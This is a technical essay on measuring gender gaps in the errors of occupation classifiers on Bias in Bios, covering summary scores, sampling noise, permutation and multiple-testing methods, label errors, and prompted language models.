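| Summary | Score in the example | Highest possible score with two genders and 28 occupations |
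|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute diagonal | 0 | 1 |
| Largest cell | 0.10 | 1 |
| Row total variation, equal average | 0.033 | 1 |
| Row total variation, by size | 0.020 | 1 |
| Term-by-term score | 0.022 | 0.071 |
| Mean Equalized Odds | 0.035 | 1 |
| Measure of Sabato and colleagues | 0.015 | 0.5 |

If a regulator set a limit of 0.05, this classifier would fail on the largest cell and pass on everything else. With 28 occupations, the same limit would mean very little for the term-by-term score, because a classifier could pass with an average row total variation of 0.70.

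The choice of summary can also change which classifier looks fairer. Suppose a second classifier is 6 points less accurate for women in each of the three occupations, with the extra errors split evenly between the two wrong labels. Its largest cell is 0.06, better than the first classifier's 0.10, but its average row total variation is also 0.06, worse than the first classifier's 0.033. Which classifier is fairer depends on whether one serious disparity is worse than several moderate ones.

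### Weighting mistakes by how bad they are

All these scores ignore what the labels mean. Calling a surgeon a physician counts as much as calling her a poet. One remedy is to give each mistake a cost $c(l,m)$, with 0 for a correct label, and compare the average cost for women and men in the occupation:

$$\sum_{m} c(l,m)\,D(l,m).$$

If misclassifying a surgeon as a physician has a penalty of 0.2 and misclassifying one as a dentist has a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.22 for women and 0.14 for men, so women are worse off by 0.08. If the two penalties are swapped, men are worse off by 0.08. If every mistake has a penalty of 1, the difference is the TPR gap with its sign reversed, which is zero here.

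Zhang and colleagues' method of training fair classifiers includes a matrix that can weight some errors more heavily than others. In practice, they weight all errors equally, and the matrix affects how the method measures accuracy, not fairness. The general form of their fairness constraints would also allow the difference between women and men to be weighted by type of error.

Sabato and colleagues' method does not require numerical weights for errors. Before calculating the score, the auditor lists, for each true occupation, which predicted labels to treat as the same. If all mistakes about surgeons are treated as equivalent, the surgeon row contains only "right" and "wrong", and its score is 0. If "physician" counts as correct for a surgeon, the row becomes 0.80 right and 0.20 wrong for women, and 0.90 right and 0.10 wrong for men. With 14.6% women, the score falls from 0.073 to 0.016,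 although the difference in "dentist" labels is as large as before. The original 0.073 came from the shortage of women labelled "physician", not from the surplus labelled "dentist", although labelling a surgeon "dentist" is probably the more harmful error.

Merging labels in this way can never raise the score. If the women's row is a mixture of baseline and different treatment, it remains a mixture with the same shares after the labels are merged. Sabato and colleagues rightly present this as a natural property for such a measure. But it also means a company can only improve its score by deciding which mistakes are equivalent after seeing its results, so it should have to fix the list of equivalent mistakes in advance.

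It isn't clear who should make that list or set the costs. Grazioso and colleagues say that under EU law, the fairness measure is chosen by providers of AI systems, standards bodies and ultimately the courts that interpret non-discrimination law. They argue that deciding how to group outcomes is an exercise of normative power that needs justification. Providers know their systems best but have an interest in a low score. Recruiters know which labels they would search for, and people in the occupation know which mistakes would lose them work. Costs based on pay data would not be neutral, because they would treat labelling a paralegal as an attorney as a benefit, even if she then never appears in a search for paralegals.

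Equal weights are simple, hard to manipulate and the same in every study, but they can give a good score to a classifier whose worst mistakes fall mainly on women. Chosen weights can correct this, though the result then depends on a judgement that others may not share. A sensible compromise is to use equal weights for the main figure and show how it changes under a few published sets of weights.

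### Which figures to publish

For an occupation classifier, the unweighted average of row total variation is a good main figure because it covers every cell and has the same scale for any number of occupations. Researchers should report it with overall accuracy and the mean absolute diagonal. The amount by which the average exceeds the mean absolute diagonal shows how much of the disparity lies in which wrong labels people get, which in the example is all of it. The largest row total variation, reported with the name of its occupation, can reveal a bad row that the average hides. Researchers who care about how many people are affected can add the average weighted by occupation size.

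None of these scores shows which gender a disparity hurts or which occupations the classifier confuses. This is another reason to publish the two confusion matrices, with the number of women and men in each row. Readers could then calculate every score above themselves and weight each error by how harmful they consider it. A hospital might consider "physician" a harmless label for a surgeon, for example, while a surgeon might disagree.

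## Telling a real disparity from sampling noise

A test set is a sample of the people a classifier might have to label. Even if the classifier were equally accurate for women and men in general, its accuracy for the women and men in the test set would differ a little by chance. These differences are tiny for professors but can be larger for occupations with very few people of one gender. The counts in this table come from *Balancing the Scales*, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

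| Occupation | Women | Men | Smaller gender in a 25% test set | 95% margin for the TPR gap | Average absolute gap if there is no real one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapper | 136 | 1,271 | 34 women | ±18 | 7.2 |
| DJ | 211 | 1,274 | 53 women | ±15 | 5.9 |
| Yoga teacher | 1,406 | 257 | 64 men | ±13 | 5.4 |
| Paralegal | 1,499 | 268 | 67 men | ±13 | 5.3 |
| Surgeon | 1,972 | 11,301 | 493 women | ±5 | 1.9 |
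| Professor | 53,290 | 64,820 | 13,323 women | ±1 | 0.5 |

The margins are for a classifier that is right about half the people of each gender, which is the accuracy that makes them widest. At 80% accuracy, they would be a fifth narrower.

For the female rappers, the standard error of the TPR (the typical size of its chance error) is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5 / 34}$, or 8.6 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of plus or minus 17 points. For the 318 or so male rappers, the standard error is 2.8 points, which brings the standard error of the gap between the two TPRs to 9.0 points. A normally distributed error averages about 0.8 standard errors in absolute value, which gives the 7.2 points in the table.

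Jourdan and colleagues drew 50 samples of Bias in Bios at each of four sizes, from 10,000 to 120,000 biographies, and trained a model on each sample. A sample of 10,000 had 51 women surgeons, of whom about 15 would be in the test portion. In most of the small samples the TPR gap for surgeons favoured men, but in some it favoured women. When they compared the stability of the gaps across all four sizes, they had to leave out 15 of the 28 occupations because, for each of these, the model trained on at least one sample never predicted the occupation for one gender.

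One recommendation for small samples is to compare the share of all women who get a label with the share of all men who get it. The difference between these shares varied much less, but it measures demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier would fail, so its stability doesn't help measure unequal errors.

### Why absolute values and maxima exaggerate disparities

Chance makes a signed gap too high in some samples and too low in others, and the errors average out. Taking the absolute value removes this cancellation, because a chance gap in either direction then counts as disparity. The result overstates the true disparity on average. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that this upward statistical bias affects all the common summaries they examined, including the average absolute deviation and the difference between the best and worst group.

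They compared one accuracy figure across many groups, but the same reasoning applies to two genders in many occupations. For squared gaps, the size of the bias is known exactly:

$$E\big[\widehat{\text{Gap}}(l)^2\big] = \text{Gap}(l)^2 + \sigma_w(l)^2 + \sigma_m(l)^2,$$

where the hat marks the gap measured in the sample, and $\sigma_w$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard errors of the women's and men's TPRs.

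Suppose a classifier correctly classifies 75% of women and 75% of men in every occupation. With the published counts and a 25% test set, its measured root-mean-square (RMS) gap would typically be about 3.5 points, and the largest of the 28 gaps would exceed 10 points about half the time. Six occupations (rapper, DJ, yoga teacher, interior designer, paralegal and dietitian) produce 63% of the noise in the RMS.

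The formula also suggests a correction, which Lum and colleagues apply to the variance between groups and trace back to the statistician William Cochran in 1954. For the RMS gap, the steps are:

1. For each occupation, estimate the sampling variance of the gap as $t_w(1-t_w)/n_w + t_m(1-t_m)/n_m$, where $t$ is the TPR and $n$ the number of people of that gender in the row.
2. Average these variances over the occupations and subtract the result from the average squared gap.
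3. If the answer is negative, replace it with zero. Then take the square root.

*Balancing the Scales* reports an RMS gap of 16.4 points for an ordinary classifier and 7.1 for one trained with women and men weighted equally in each occupation. If TPRs are around 75%, the correction lowers the gaps to about 16.0 and 6.1. Noise therefore matters most for classifiers closest to equality, and it makes their improvement over the ordinary classifier look slightly smaller than it is.

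Sampling noise affects row total variation more, because this measure adds up the absolute values of 28 noisy cells. Suppose the classifier is right about half of the rappers of each gender and there is no real gender difference. Row total variation for rappers would still average about 0.30 if the errors were spread evenly over the 27 wrong labels, or about 0.14 if they fell on only five. For professors it would average at most 0.02. An average that gives every occupation equal weight should therefore appear next to the value that chance alone would produce, which the permutation test below supplies. Subtracting that value would overcorrect, because chance inflates an absolute difference much less when the real difference is large.

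### Intervals and the bootstrap

For a single cell of the difference matrix, an approximate 95% interval is

$$D(l,m) \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n_w} + \frac{v(1-v)}{n_m}},$$

where $w$ and $v$ are the shares of women and men in occupation $l$ who get label $m$. This works when a reasonable number of people of each gender get the label and a reasonable number don't. It fails for empty cells. If none of the 34 female rappers is labelled "painter", the formula treats their true rate as exactly zero.

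Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, approximate such rates with a beta distribution, which in effect adds one imaginary person who gets the label and one who doesn't. For 0 out of 34, this gives an interval from 0.1% to 10%. They also propose a test of how unusual a small group's score would be if its true rate were the larger group's observed rate. This is reasonable for rappers because the men's rate is fairly precise, but for personal trainers (654 women and 778 men), ignoring the noise in one gender's rate would understate the standard error of the gap by about a quarter.

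The bootstrap avoids formulas by imitating the sampling:

1. In each occupation, draw as many women as the test set contains, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Do the same for the men.
2. Recalculate both confusion matrices and the difference matrix.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.
4. For each cell, take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

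Resampling people within each gender and occupation keeps every row of the confusion matrix the same size. This works for individual cells with enough people in them, but not for empty cells. If no women in an occupation received a particular label, resampling them will never produce that label.

The bootstrap also fails badly for summaries such as the RMS gap, because it counts sampling noise twice. The observed rates already differ from the true ones by chance, and each resample differs by chance from the observed rates. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with 5,000 people in total and checked how often a 95% bootstrap interval for the variance between groups contained the true value. The double correction subtracts the noise from both sources.

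| Simulated groups | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy, equal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal accuracy, unequal sizes | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Unequal accuracy, equal sizes | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal accuracy, unequal sizes | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups were equal, the ordinary bootstrap never gave an interval that included the true value. The same problem appeared in real census data. The uncorrected intervals implied that an income classifier's TPR differed between racial groups and between age groups, but after the double correction, the intervals included zero.

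### Shuffling gender within each occupation

A permutation test asks how often chance alone would produce a disparity as large as the observed one. For multi-class Equalized Odds, it works as follows:

1. Calculate a summary of the difference matrix, such as the average row total variation.
2. Within each true occupation, shuffle the gender labels among the people. Everyone keeps their true occupation and their predicted label, and the numbers of women and men in the occupation stay the same.
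3. Recalculate the summary.
4. Repeat, say, 9,999 times.
5. Count the shuffles that give a summary at least as large as the original, add 1, and divide by 10,000. The result is the p-value.

The mean of the shuffled summaries is the chance level that should accompany a published row total variation.

The test suits Equalized Odds, which *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) defines as each group in an occupation receiving each predicted label at the same rate as everyone in that occupation. If this holds, the gender labels within an occupation carry no information about the predictions, so every shuffle of those labels is as likely as the original arrangement. A small p-value is then evidence against Equalized Odds. Base rates can't cause a false alarm, because the shuffle doesn't change anyone's occupation.

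Shuffling gender across the whole test set can raise too many false alarms. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) simulated two groups of 200 people, with about 160 positive cases in one and 40 in the other. The classifier was 90% accurate for both, so a test at the 5% level should have raised a false alarm 5% of the time, but a test using a plain shuffle did so 12.2% of the time. The shuffle gives each group about 100 positive cases, and the difference in error rates among positive cases then has a standard error of 4.2 points. With the actual 160 and 40 cases, the standard error is 5.3 points, so chance differences are flagged as significant too often. Dividing the difference by its estimated standard error lowered the false alarm rate to 4.9%, while a basic bootstrap gave 10.8%.

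DiCiccio and colleagues also describe shuffling separately within positive and negative cases, which is the two-class form of the procedure above. They justify this by assuming that people with the same true outcome have the same distribution of features in both groups. For a summary that uses only the predicted labels, it is enough to assume that these people's labels have the same distribution in both groups.

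*A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (2020) notes that formula-based tests become complicated for Equalized Odds, which requires several quantities to match at once, because the test must account for how these vary together. A permutation test that shuffles whole people accounts for this automatically.

A p-value depends on both the size of a disparity and the amount of data. A gap of 1.2 points for professors could be statistically significant, although few people would worry about it. For rappers, a test would miss a real gap of 15 points more often than not, and the gap would have to be about 25 points to have an 80% chance of detection. A non-significant result for rappers is therefore weak evidence of equality. One way to address the problem for professors is to test whether the disparity exceeds some tolerance instead of whether it is exactly zero, as *Statistical Inference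 for Fairness Auditing* (2023) does.

*Measures of classification bias derived from sample size analysis* (2026) measures a disparity by the number of people a test would need to detect it, with fewer people meaning a larger disparity. By this standard, error rates of 1% and 2% are much further apart than 50% and 51%. Detecting the first difference with 80% probability takes about 2,300 people per group, and detecting the second takes about 39,000. This measure could be useful for the many cells in a difference matrix with tiny values, where plain differences look negligible.

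### Testing 784 cells

A researcher can find out which cells differ by running the shuffle for each one, counting only whether people got that label. This is equivalent to Fisher's exact test, which statistics packages include. But 784 tests at the 5% level could produce up to about 39 false alarms on average if the classifier satisfied Equalized Odds perfectly.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* (2025) uses it for two-class Equalized Odds, which needs two tests, each at a level of 0.025. With one test for each of 784 cells, the level falls to 0.000064, and a gap for rappers would have to reach about 36 points to be statistically significant.

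The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the cells that the researcher flags:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Choose an acceptable false discovery rate $q$, such as 0.05.
3. Find the largest $k$ for which the $k$-th p-value is at most $kq/784$.
4. Flag the cells with the $k$ smallest p-values.

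If 20 of the 784 cells have p-values of 0.001 or less, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure flags all 20, because its threshold for the 20th-smallest p-value is 20 × 0.05/784, or about 0.0013. Bonferroni might flag none of them. But perhaps one of the 20 is a false alarm, and we can't tell which.

Later work applies this procedure to fairness audits. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* calculates p-values with a bootstrap and proves that the procedure controls the false discovery rate in large samples when the groups don't overlap or the outcomes are binary. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) calculates the p-values differently, and can also look for groups whose disparity is below a tolerance. Cells in the same row of a difference matrix are harder to handle because they sum to zero, which makes their tests dependent. A cautious researcher can divide the thresholds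 by about 7.2 (the sum of 1/k for k from 1 to 784), which guarantees control of the false discovery rate however the tests depend on one another.

It also helps to exclude cells with too few people to reach significance. If only one rapper in the test set gets the label "dentist", the p-value can't fall below 0.097, even if that rapper is a woman. Researchers can exclude such cells in advance without biasing the results, as long as they choose them by the combined number of women and men, which the shuffle doesn't change. Another option is to test 28 rows instead of 784 cells. This requires less data, but a flagged row doesn't show which labels are responsible.

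### Pooling, smoothing and repeating

A category combining DJs and rappers would have about 87 women in the test set, and the 95% margin for their TPR would shrink from 17 points for rappers alone to 11. But the combined row couldn't show a disparity that affects only one of the two occupations. Adding composers would also hide a classifier's tendency to label female DJs as composers, which Maity and colleagues found.

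Pooling can create a disparity too. Rappers are 39% of the women in the combined category and 50% of the men. If the classifier finds 50% of rappers and 80% of DJs, regardless of gender, the combined TPR is 68% for women and 65% for men. Giving each occupation the same weight for both genders removes this false gap. Researchers should also choose the categories before seeing the test results. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* suggests using one part of the data to find groups worth testing and another part to test them. In Bias in Bios, the validation set could be used to find the groups.

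Smoothing keeps the occupations separate but adds imaginary people to small rows. The simplest version adds one to every cell. For rappers, this adds 28 imaginary people to the 34 real women and 28 to the 318 real men. If the classifier correctly classifies half of each gender, the smoothed TPR is 18/62 for women and 160/346 for men, or 29% and 46%. The 17-point gap comes entirely from the smoothing. Kher, Do and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers*, met a similar problem on Bias in Bios, although they measured demographic parity. Their method starts with one imaginary count for each of the 28 occupations, which inflated the estimated gaps for rarely queried models.

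Briscoe and colleagues instead add imaginary people who resemble the rest of the data. In two-class experiments with samples of 5 to 150 people, this always brought the estimates closer to the values for the full group. In a row of the confusion matrix, the method might add 10 imaginary women to the 34 real women rappers, labeled in the same proportions as the men. Every difference between the women's and men's rates would then shrink to 34/44, or 77%, of its observed size. The women's rates may well be more accurate on average, but adding the imaginary women assumes part of the equality that an audit is supposed to test.

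Some studies omit small occupations. When *Balancing the Scales* kept only the eight occupations with at least 1,000 test biographies for each gender, the ordinary classifier's RMS gap fell from 16.4 to 8.3. Noise accounted for only about 0.4 points of the 16.4, so it can't explain most of the drop. The eight-way task is easier, and the omitted occupations probably have larger real gaps, so leaving them out hides some of the worst results.

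Researchers also repeat the training with different random seeds, which change details such as the model's starting values. The figure of 16.4 is an average over five seeds, and the standard deviation of 0.5 measures how much the result varies between training runs. If every run uses the same test set, the same 34 female rappers appear each time, so adding seeds doesn't make the sample more representative. Variation between seeds doesn't matter for an audit of one finished classifier.

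Jourdan and colleagues drew new training and test data for every model, so their results reflect variation in both. But any two of their samples of 120,000 biographies share nearly a third of their entries. Tests that treat the 50 models as independent can therefore overstate the evidence, and training more models would make the results look more certain even though the full dataset would include no more people.

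Cross-validation reduces the margin of error without new data. The researcher splits the biographies into four parts and trains four classifiers, testing each on the part left out of its training. All 136 female rappers are then used for testing, which halves the margin of error for their TPR to about 8 points. The result describes the training method rather than any one of the four classifiers.

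### When the labels are wrong

All these methods assume the recorded occupations and genders are correct. If they aren't, more data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity.

Wrong gender labels usually make disparities look smaller because they mix the two groups. Suppose a random 2% of rappers have the wrong gender label. Because men far outnumber women, about 26 of the 136 people recorded as women would actually be men. Every measured difference between women and men would then shrink to about 81% of its true size, so a gap of 20 points would appear as 16. A larger sample with the same proportions would not correct this.

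Errors in recorded gender may not be random. If women whose biographies resemble men's are misrecorded more often, the gap could shift in either direction. An auditor who has only names or résumés, without pronouns, may also need to predict gender. *De-Biasing the Bias* (2024) offers a sensitivity analysis for such cases that estimates the error in a disparity under different assumptions about the predictions' accuracy. It stresses that this error depends on whether the classifier's mistakes and the gender mistakes tend to affect the same people. *Estimating and Controlling for Equalized Odds via Sensitive Attribute Predictors* (2022) takes a more cautious approach for two-class problems and derives the largest true violation of Equalized Odds consistent with the observed data.

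Wrong occupation labels can create a disparity even when the classifier treats men and women alike. Suppose a classifier identifies 90% of real surgeons and 5% of real physicians as surgeons, regardless of gender. Suppose also that 10% of the women recorded as physicians are really surgeons who described themselves as physicians, compared with 2% of the men. The classifier will then identify 13.5% of the women in the physician row as surgeons, but 6.7% of the men. The shuffle test would correctly detect this difference of 6.8 points, and a larger test set would make it more statistically significant.

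Detecting the mistake requires outside information. A researcher could check a random sample of the women and men in the physician row against medical registers, estimate the share of real surgeons for each gender, and recalculate the difference. The sample should include people the classifier got right as well as those it got wrong, because checking only its apparent mistakes would make it look better than it is.

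## Measuring language models that are prompted to name an occupation

A general language model can classify occupations without training on labelled biographies. The researcher gives it a prompt with a biography, the list of 28 occupations and a request to choose one. This is called zero-shot prompting if the prompt includes no solved examples. Confusion matrices, the difference matrix and the shuffle test work as before, since they require only each person's gender, true occupation and predicted occupation. But the prompt now affects the predictions, and the model may give an answer that isn't on the list.

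### A classifier without a training set

Maity and colleagues weighted their training biographies so that women and men counted equally in each occupation. A prompted model isn't trained on these biographies, so there are none to weight. Its associations between gender and jobs come from a huge body of text that the researcher usually can't inspect. It also hasn't learned how common each occupation is in Bias in Bios. A trained classifier is trained on about 20 attorneys for every paralegal, whereas a prompt lists each occupation once, so the two models may well confuse different jobs.

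The researcher doesn't have to set aside biographies to train a prompted model, so the test can include all 136 women rappers, which halves the margin of error for their TPR.

This assumes that the model wasn't trained on the biographies. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* notes that they come from Common Crawl, an archive that developers often use to train language models. The training data may therefore include the complete biographies, including the first sentence, which states the occupation, and some of the model's correct answers could be memorized. If biographies of male surgeons were copied online more often than those of female surgeons, memorization could even create a TPR gap. A researcher could check by testing the model on biographies published after its training data ends. I know of no study that has done this for Bias in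 Bios.

The wording of the prompt matters too. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (February 2026) tested two of Meta's models, Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2 (3 billion), with several prompts meant to reduce bias.

| Prompt | Llama-3.1 accuracy | Llama-3.1 RMS gap | Llama-3.2 accuracy | Llama-3.2 RMS gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.4% | 28.5 | 71.5% | 25.6 |
| Asks the model to be fair | 73.7% | 28.9 | 70.5% | 30.9 |
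| First asks which choices rely on invalid assumptions | 76.5% | 25.9 | 70.7% | 30.2 |
| DDP, based on a causal analysis of bias | 77.1% | 30.4 | 54.9% | 29.1 |

The DDP prompt made Llama-3.1 almost 5 points more accurate and Llama-3.2 almost 17 points less accurate. Because a model's results depend on its prompt, an audit should use the same prompt as the recruiter's software.

Prompted models can show the same pattern that De-Arteaga and colleagues found in trained classifiers. *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations* (2025) gave biographies to Llama-3.1-8B and compared its TPR for people with different first names. When people had masculine names, the model recognised pastors, who are mostly men, more often and dietitians, who are mostly women, less often.

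### Refusals and answers outside the list

A trained classifier always picks one of its 28 labels. A prompted model may decline to guess, name two jobs, or answer "nurse practitioner" when the list only has "nurse". Leaving such answers out can hide a disparity, as in this invented example:

| Surgeons | Predicted surgeon | Predicted physician | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
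| Men | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Difference | −0.12 | −0.04 | +0.16 |

If the researcher drops the unusable answers, the TPR is 0.60/0.80 = 75% for women and 0.72/0.96 = 75% for men, so the gap disappears. But a recruiter who searches for surgeons would find 60% of the women and 72% of the men.

The remedy is to give these answers their own column. The matrix then has 28 rows and 29 columns, each row still sums to 1, and row total variation is computed as before (0.16 here). Missing answers are better kept separate from wrong labels because the software might pass those biographies to a person, who could label them correctly. Refusals and off-list answers could also have separate columns, since a researcher can often match "nurse practitioner" to "nurse" but can't get a label from a refusal. Researchers should fix the matching rules before anyone looks at the results by gender.

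Another approach is to guarantee a usable answer for every biography. Kher and colleagues, in an October 2026 study, restricted each model's output to the 28 occupation names. Proskurina and colleagues, in August, compared the probabilities that the model assigned to two named occupations and took the more probable occupation as its answer. Neither method can measure how often the model would otherwise have refused.

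The February study doesn't report how it counted unusable answers, but its accuracy figures suggest that it may have left them out. With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.2 was right about 68.68% of the men, 74.84% of the women and 71.47% of everyone, which is only possible if about 55% of the people counted were men. After the researchers altered some of the model's neurons with a method called BBA, the figures were 70.01%, 79.41% and 75.00%, which implies that about 47% were men. The same biographies should give the same share both times. Leaving out unusable answers would explain the drop if they were more common for men after the change, but so would a misprint.

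### An overall gap of 6 points and an RMS gap of 28

With the ordinary prompt, Llama-3.1 had an overall TPR gap of 6.05 points and an RMS gap of 28.50 points. The overall gap can be much smaller than the RMS gap because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the overall figure but not in the RMS. For example, if the gap were +34 points in 14 occupations and −22 in the other 14, the mean would be 6 and the RMS 28.6.

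The overall figure of 6.05 also differs from the 7.23-point gap between the model's accuracy for women (76.39%) and men (69.16%). That gap depends on base rates, since accuracy would be higher for women if more of them worked in occupations that the model classifies more accurately. The 6.05 may be an average over occupations, but the paper doesn't give a formula.

A few extreme occupations could produce the same RMS. Gaps of 100 points in two occupations and about 10 points in the other 26 would give 28.4. A gap of 100 points can easily happen if the test includes only one woman in an occupation and the model misclassifies her.

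The size of the test set therefore matters a great deal. The researchers used a reduced version of the data, Laboratoire Hubert Curien's *Bias_in_Bios_stratify*, which has about 104,000 biographies: 100,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. The full dataset has about 99,000 test biographies. If the small test set has the same proportions as the full data, it includes about one woman rapper, one woman DJ and one man who teaches yoga.

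At 75% accuracy, chance alone would typically produce an RMS gap of 3.5 points on a test set of about 98,000 biographies, but about 25 points on a test set of 2,000. Llama-3.1's RMS gap of 28.50 would then be only slightly larger than we would expect from a model with no real gaps.

However, the researchers don't report which part of the data they used, and since they weren't training a classifier, they could have tested the model on the 100,000 "training" biographies. In that case, chance would explain almost none of the 28.50. This reading fits better with the result for BBA, which reduced Llama-3.2's RMS gap to 10.48 at 75% accuracy. That would be surprisingly low if chance alone produced a gap of about 25. A gap that low could still occur with 2,000 biographies if the model misclassified everyone in the rarest occupations, because the gaps for those occupations would be zero. Without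 the number of women and men in each occupation, the RMS gap is hard to interpret.

### Comparing the overall mix of predicted jobs

The October study is larger and describes its test data more fully. Kher and colleagues ran 16 open models with 0.36 to 9 billion parameters on 30,000 biographies drawn at random from the test set. Women made up 46.1% of the sample, and professors made up 30.0%. The models' accuracy ranged from 13.9% to 74.6%.

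For each model, the researchers compared the jobs it predicted for all the women with those it predicted for all the men:

$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{m} \left| P(\hat{Y}=m \mid G=\text{woman}) - P(\hat{Y}=m \mid G=\text{man}) \right|.$$

The formula resembles row total variation but doesn't condition on the true occupation, so it measures demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier would violate on these data. I estimate that a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 23 points, based on approximate occupation sizes and the gender balances that Proskurina and colleagues list.

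| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in predicted jobs (points) |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 13.9% | 24.3 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 28.7% | 13.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 56.8% | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 66.8% | 20.7 |
| Gemma2-2B | 66.9% | 27.7 |
| Gemma2-9B | 74.6% | 23.5 |
| Always answers "professor" | 30.0% | 0 |
| Perfect classifier | 100% | about 23 |

SmolLM2-1.7B has the smallest gap of the 16 models, but it is less accurate than a classifier that calls everyone a professor. Gemma2-9B's gap is close to that of a perfect classifier, which doesn't show that its errors are equal for women and men. The predicted mix for each gender is

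$$P(\hat{Y}=m \mid G=g) = \sum_{l} P(Y=l \mid G=g)\; C_g(l,m),$$

so it combines base rates with the confusion matrix, and very different matrices can produce the same mix. A model could call some women surgeons physicians and an equal number of women physicians surgeons, without changing the mix at all.

A gap larger than the perfect classifier's is evidence of unequal errors, though. If the perfect classifier's gap is 23 points, we could match 77% of the women with 77% of the men in the same occupations. Under Equalized Odds, the matched women and men would get every label at the same rates, so only the remaining 23% could contribute to a gap. A model that satisfies Equalized Odds therefore can't have a gap above 23 points, apart from chance. The gaps of 28.7 points for OLMo2-7B and 27.7 for Gemma2-2B suggest that these models violate Equalized Odds, although my estimate of 23 is rough.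 A gap below 23 points can occur with either equal or unequal errors.

The choice of measure affects which model looks best. Kher and colleagues score each model by multiplying its gap by a weight and subtracting the result from its accuracy. In their results, Gemma2-9B scores highest at low weights, but SmolLM2-1.7B scores highest once a point of gap counts for more than about 5 points of accuracy. Above a weight of about 7, SmolLM2-1.7B would score higher than a perfect classifier. They note that their method also works with Equalized Odds. They have the true occupation, gender and prediction for every biography, so they could calculate the full confusion matrices without rerunning the models.

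### Choosing between two jobs after training on synthetic text

Proskurina and colleagues studied whether gender gaps grow when a language model trains on its own text. They first trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on 27,752 human-written biographies, with equal numbers from each occupation. For five rounds, the model then wrote new biographies and trained on them. In the "seeded" setup, it continued the first 30 tokens of a real biography. In the "few-shot" setup, it wrote a new biography after seeing three real ones. The researchers either kept training the same model or went back to an earlier version at the start of each round.

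The paper tested the models on about 19,600 human-written biographies. For each biography, the model chose between the person's true occupation and a fixed alternative. The paper defines its summary measure without a square root, but the published values match the figures for individual occupations only if the root is taken, so they are root-mean-square (RMS) gaps in percentage points.

| Training text | RMS gap over rounds 1 to 5 |
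|---|---|
| Seeded, same model throughout | 15.8, 15.4, 15.9, 20.4, 19.4 |
| Few-shot, same model throughout | 16.4, 18.8, 15.6, 13.9, 13.5 |
| Seeded, earlier model each round | 17.5, 17.4, 14.2, 18.3, 17.9 |
| Few-shot, earlier model each round | 16.4, 16.4, 18.2, 19.7, 18.9 |

The gap was 13.2 before training on synthetic text and higher in all 20 results afterward. A comparison model that kept training on the human biographies stayed between 11.3 and 13.2. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell from 42% to 35% over the same period, so a loss of general ability doesn't by itself widen the gaps. The increase isn't steady. In the few-shot version that kept training the same model, the gap had almost returned to its starting level by the fifth round, by which time accuracy had fallen from 80% to 72%.

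With only two options, the TPR gap also shows which mistake the model makes more often for one gender. The next table gives the gaps for the seeded version that kept training the same model. The paper subtracts women's TPRs from men's, so I reversed the signs.

| True occupation | Alternative | TPR gap before synthetic text | TPR gap after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Physician | +8.8 | +42.8 |
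| Attorney | Paralegal | −20.5 | −49.0 |
| Professor | Teacher | −21.7 | −31.2 |
| Pastor | Teacher | −43.8 | −42.3 |
| Interior designer | Architect | +30.1 | +20.7 |
| Surgeon | Dentist | −4.4 | +0.2 |

By the end, the model misclassified women attorneys as paralegals 49 percentage points more often than men attorneys, and men nurses as physicians 43 points more often than women nurses. These errors follow familiar stereotypes, and they got much worse. But the gap for interior designers narrowed, and the one for surgeons disappeared. The gap for fashion models went from 21 points in women's favour after the fourth round to 24 points in men's favour after the fifth, so the result for one occupation in one round isn't very reliable.

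These 28 comparisons can't be combined into a confusion matrix, because each biography had only one possible wrong answer. For example, the test can't show whether the model would have called a woman surgeon a physician, because "physician" wasn't an option. Recruitment software also wouldn't know in advance that a person was either a surgeon or a dentist. The gaps aren't comparable with those from a 28-way task.

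### No full matrices and no frontier models

A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that publishes a prompted model's full confusion matrices for women and men on this task, and none that tests a frontier model (one of the most capable models from the leading AI companies). The largest model that the three 2026 studies tested on the biographies has 9 billion parameters. These studies' results are weak evidence about frontier models, which may be more accurate, refuse more often or remember more of the biographies.

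*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée et al., 2026) describes how outside auditors can test an unpublished model using only queries and the model's answers. The method measures demographic parity, but according to the paper, it extends to Equalized Odds if the auditors know the true labels, which Bias in Bios provides.

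## Changing the classifier to narrow the disparities

A developer who finds that a classifier makes errors at different rates for women and men can change how much each biography counts in training, add a penalty for gender gaps during training, or adjust the predictions of a trained model. These methods differ in whether they require data on people's gender, which cells of the confusion matrices they change, and how much they reduce accuracy. Some loss of accuracy is likely, because a classifier trained only for accuracy uses gender wherever it helps distinguish similar jobs.

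### Changing how much each biography counts

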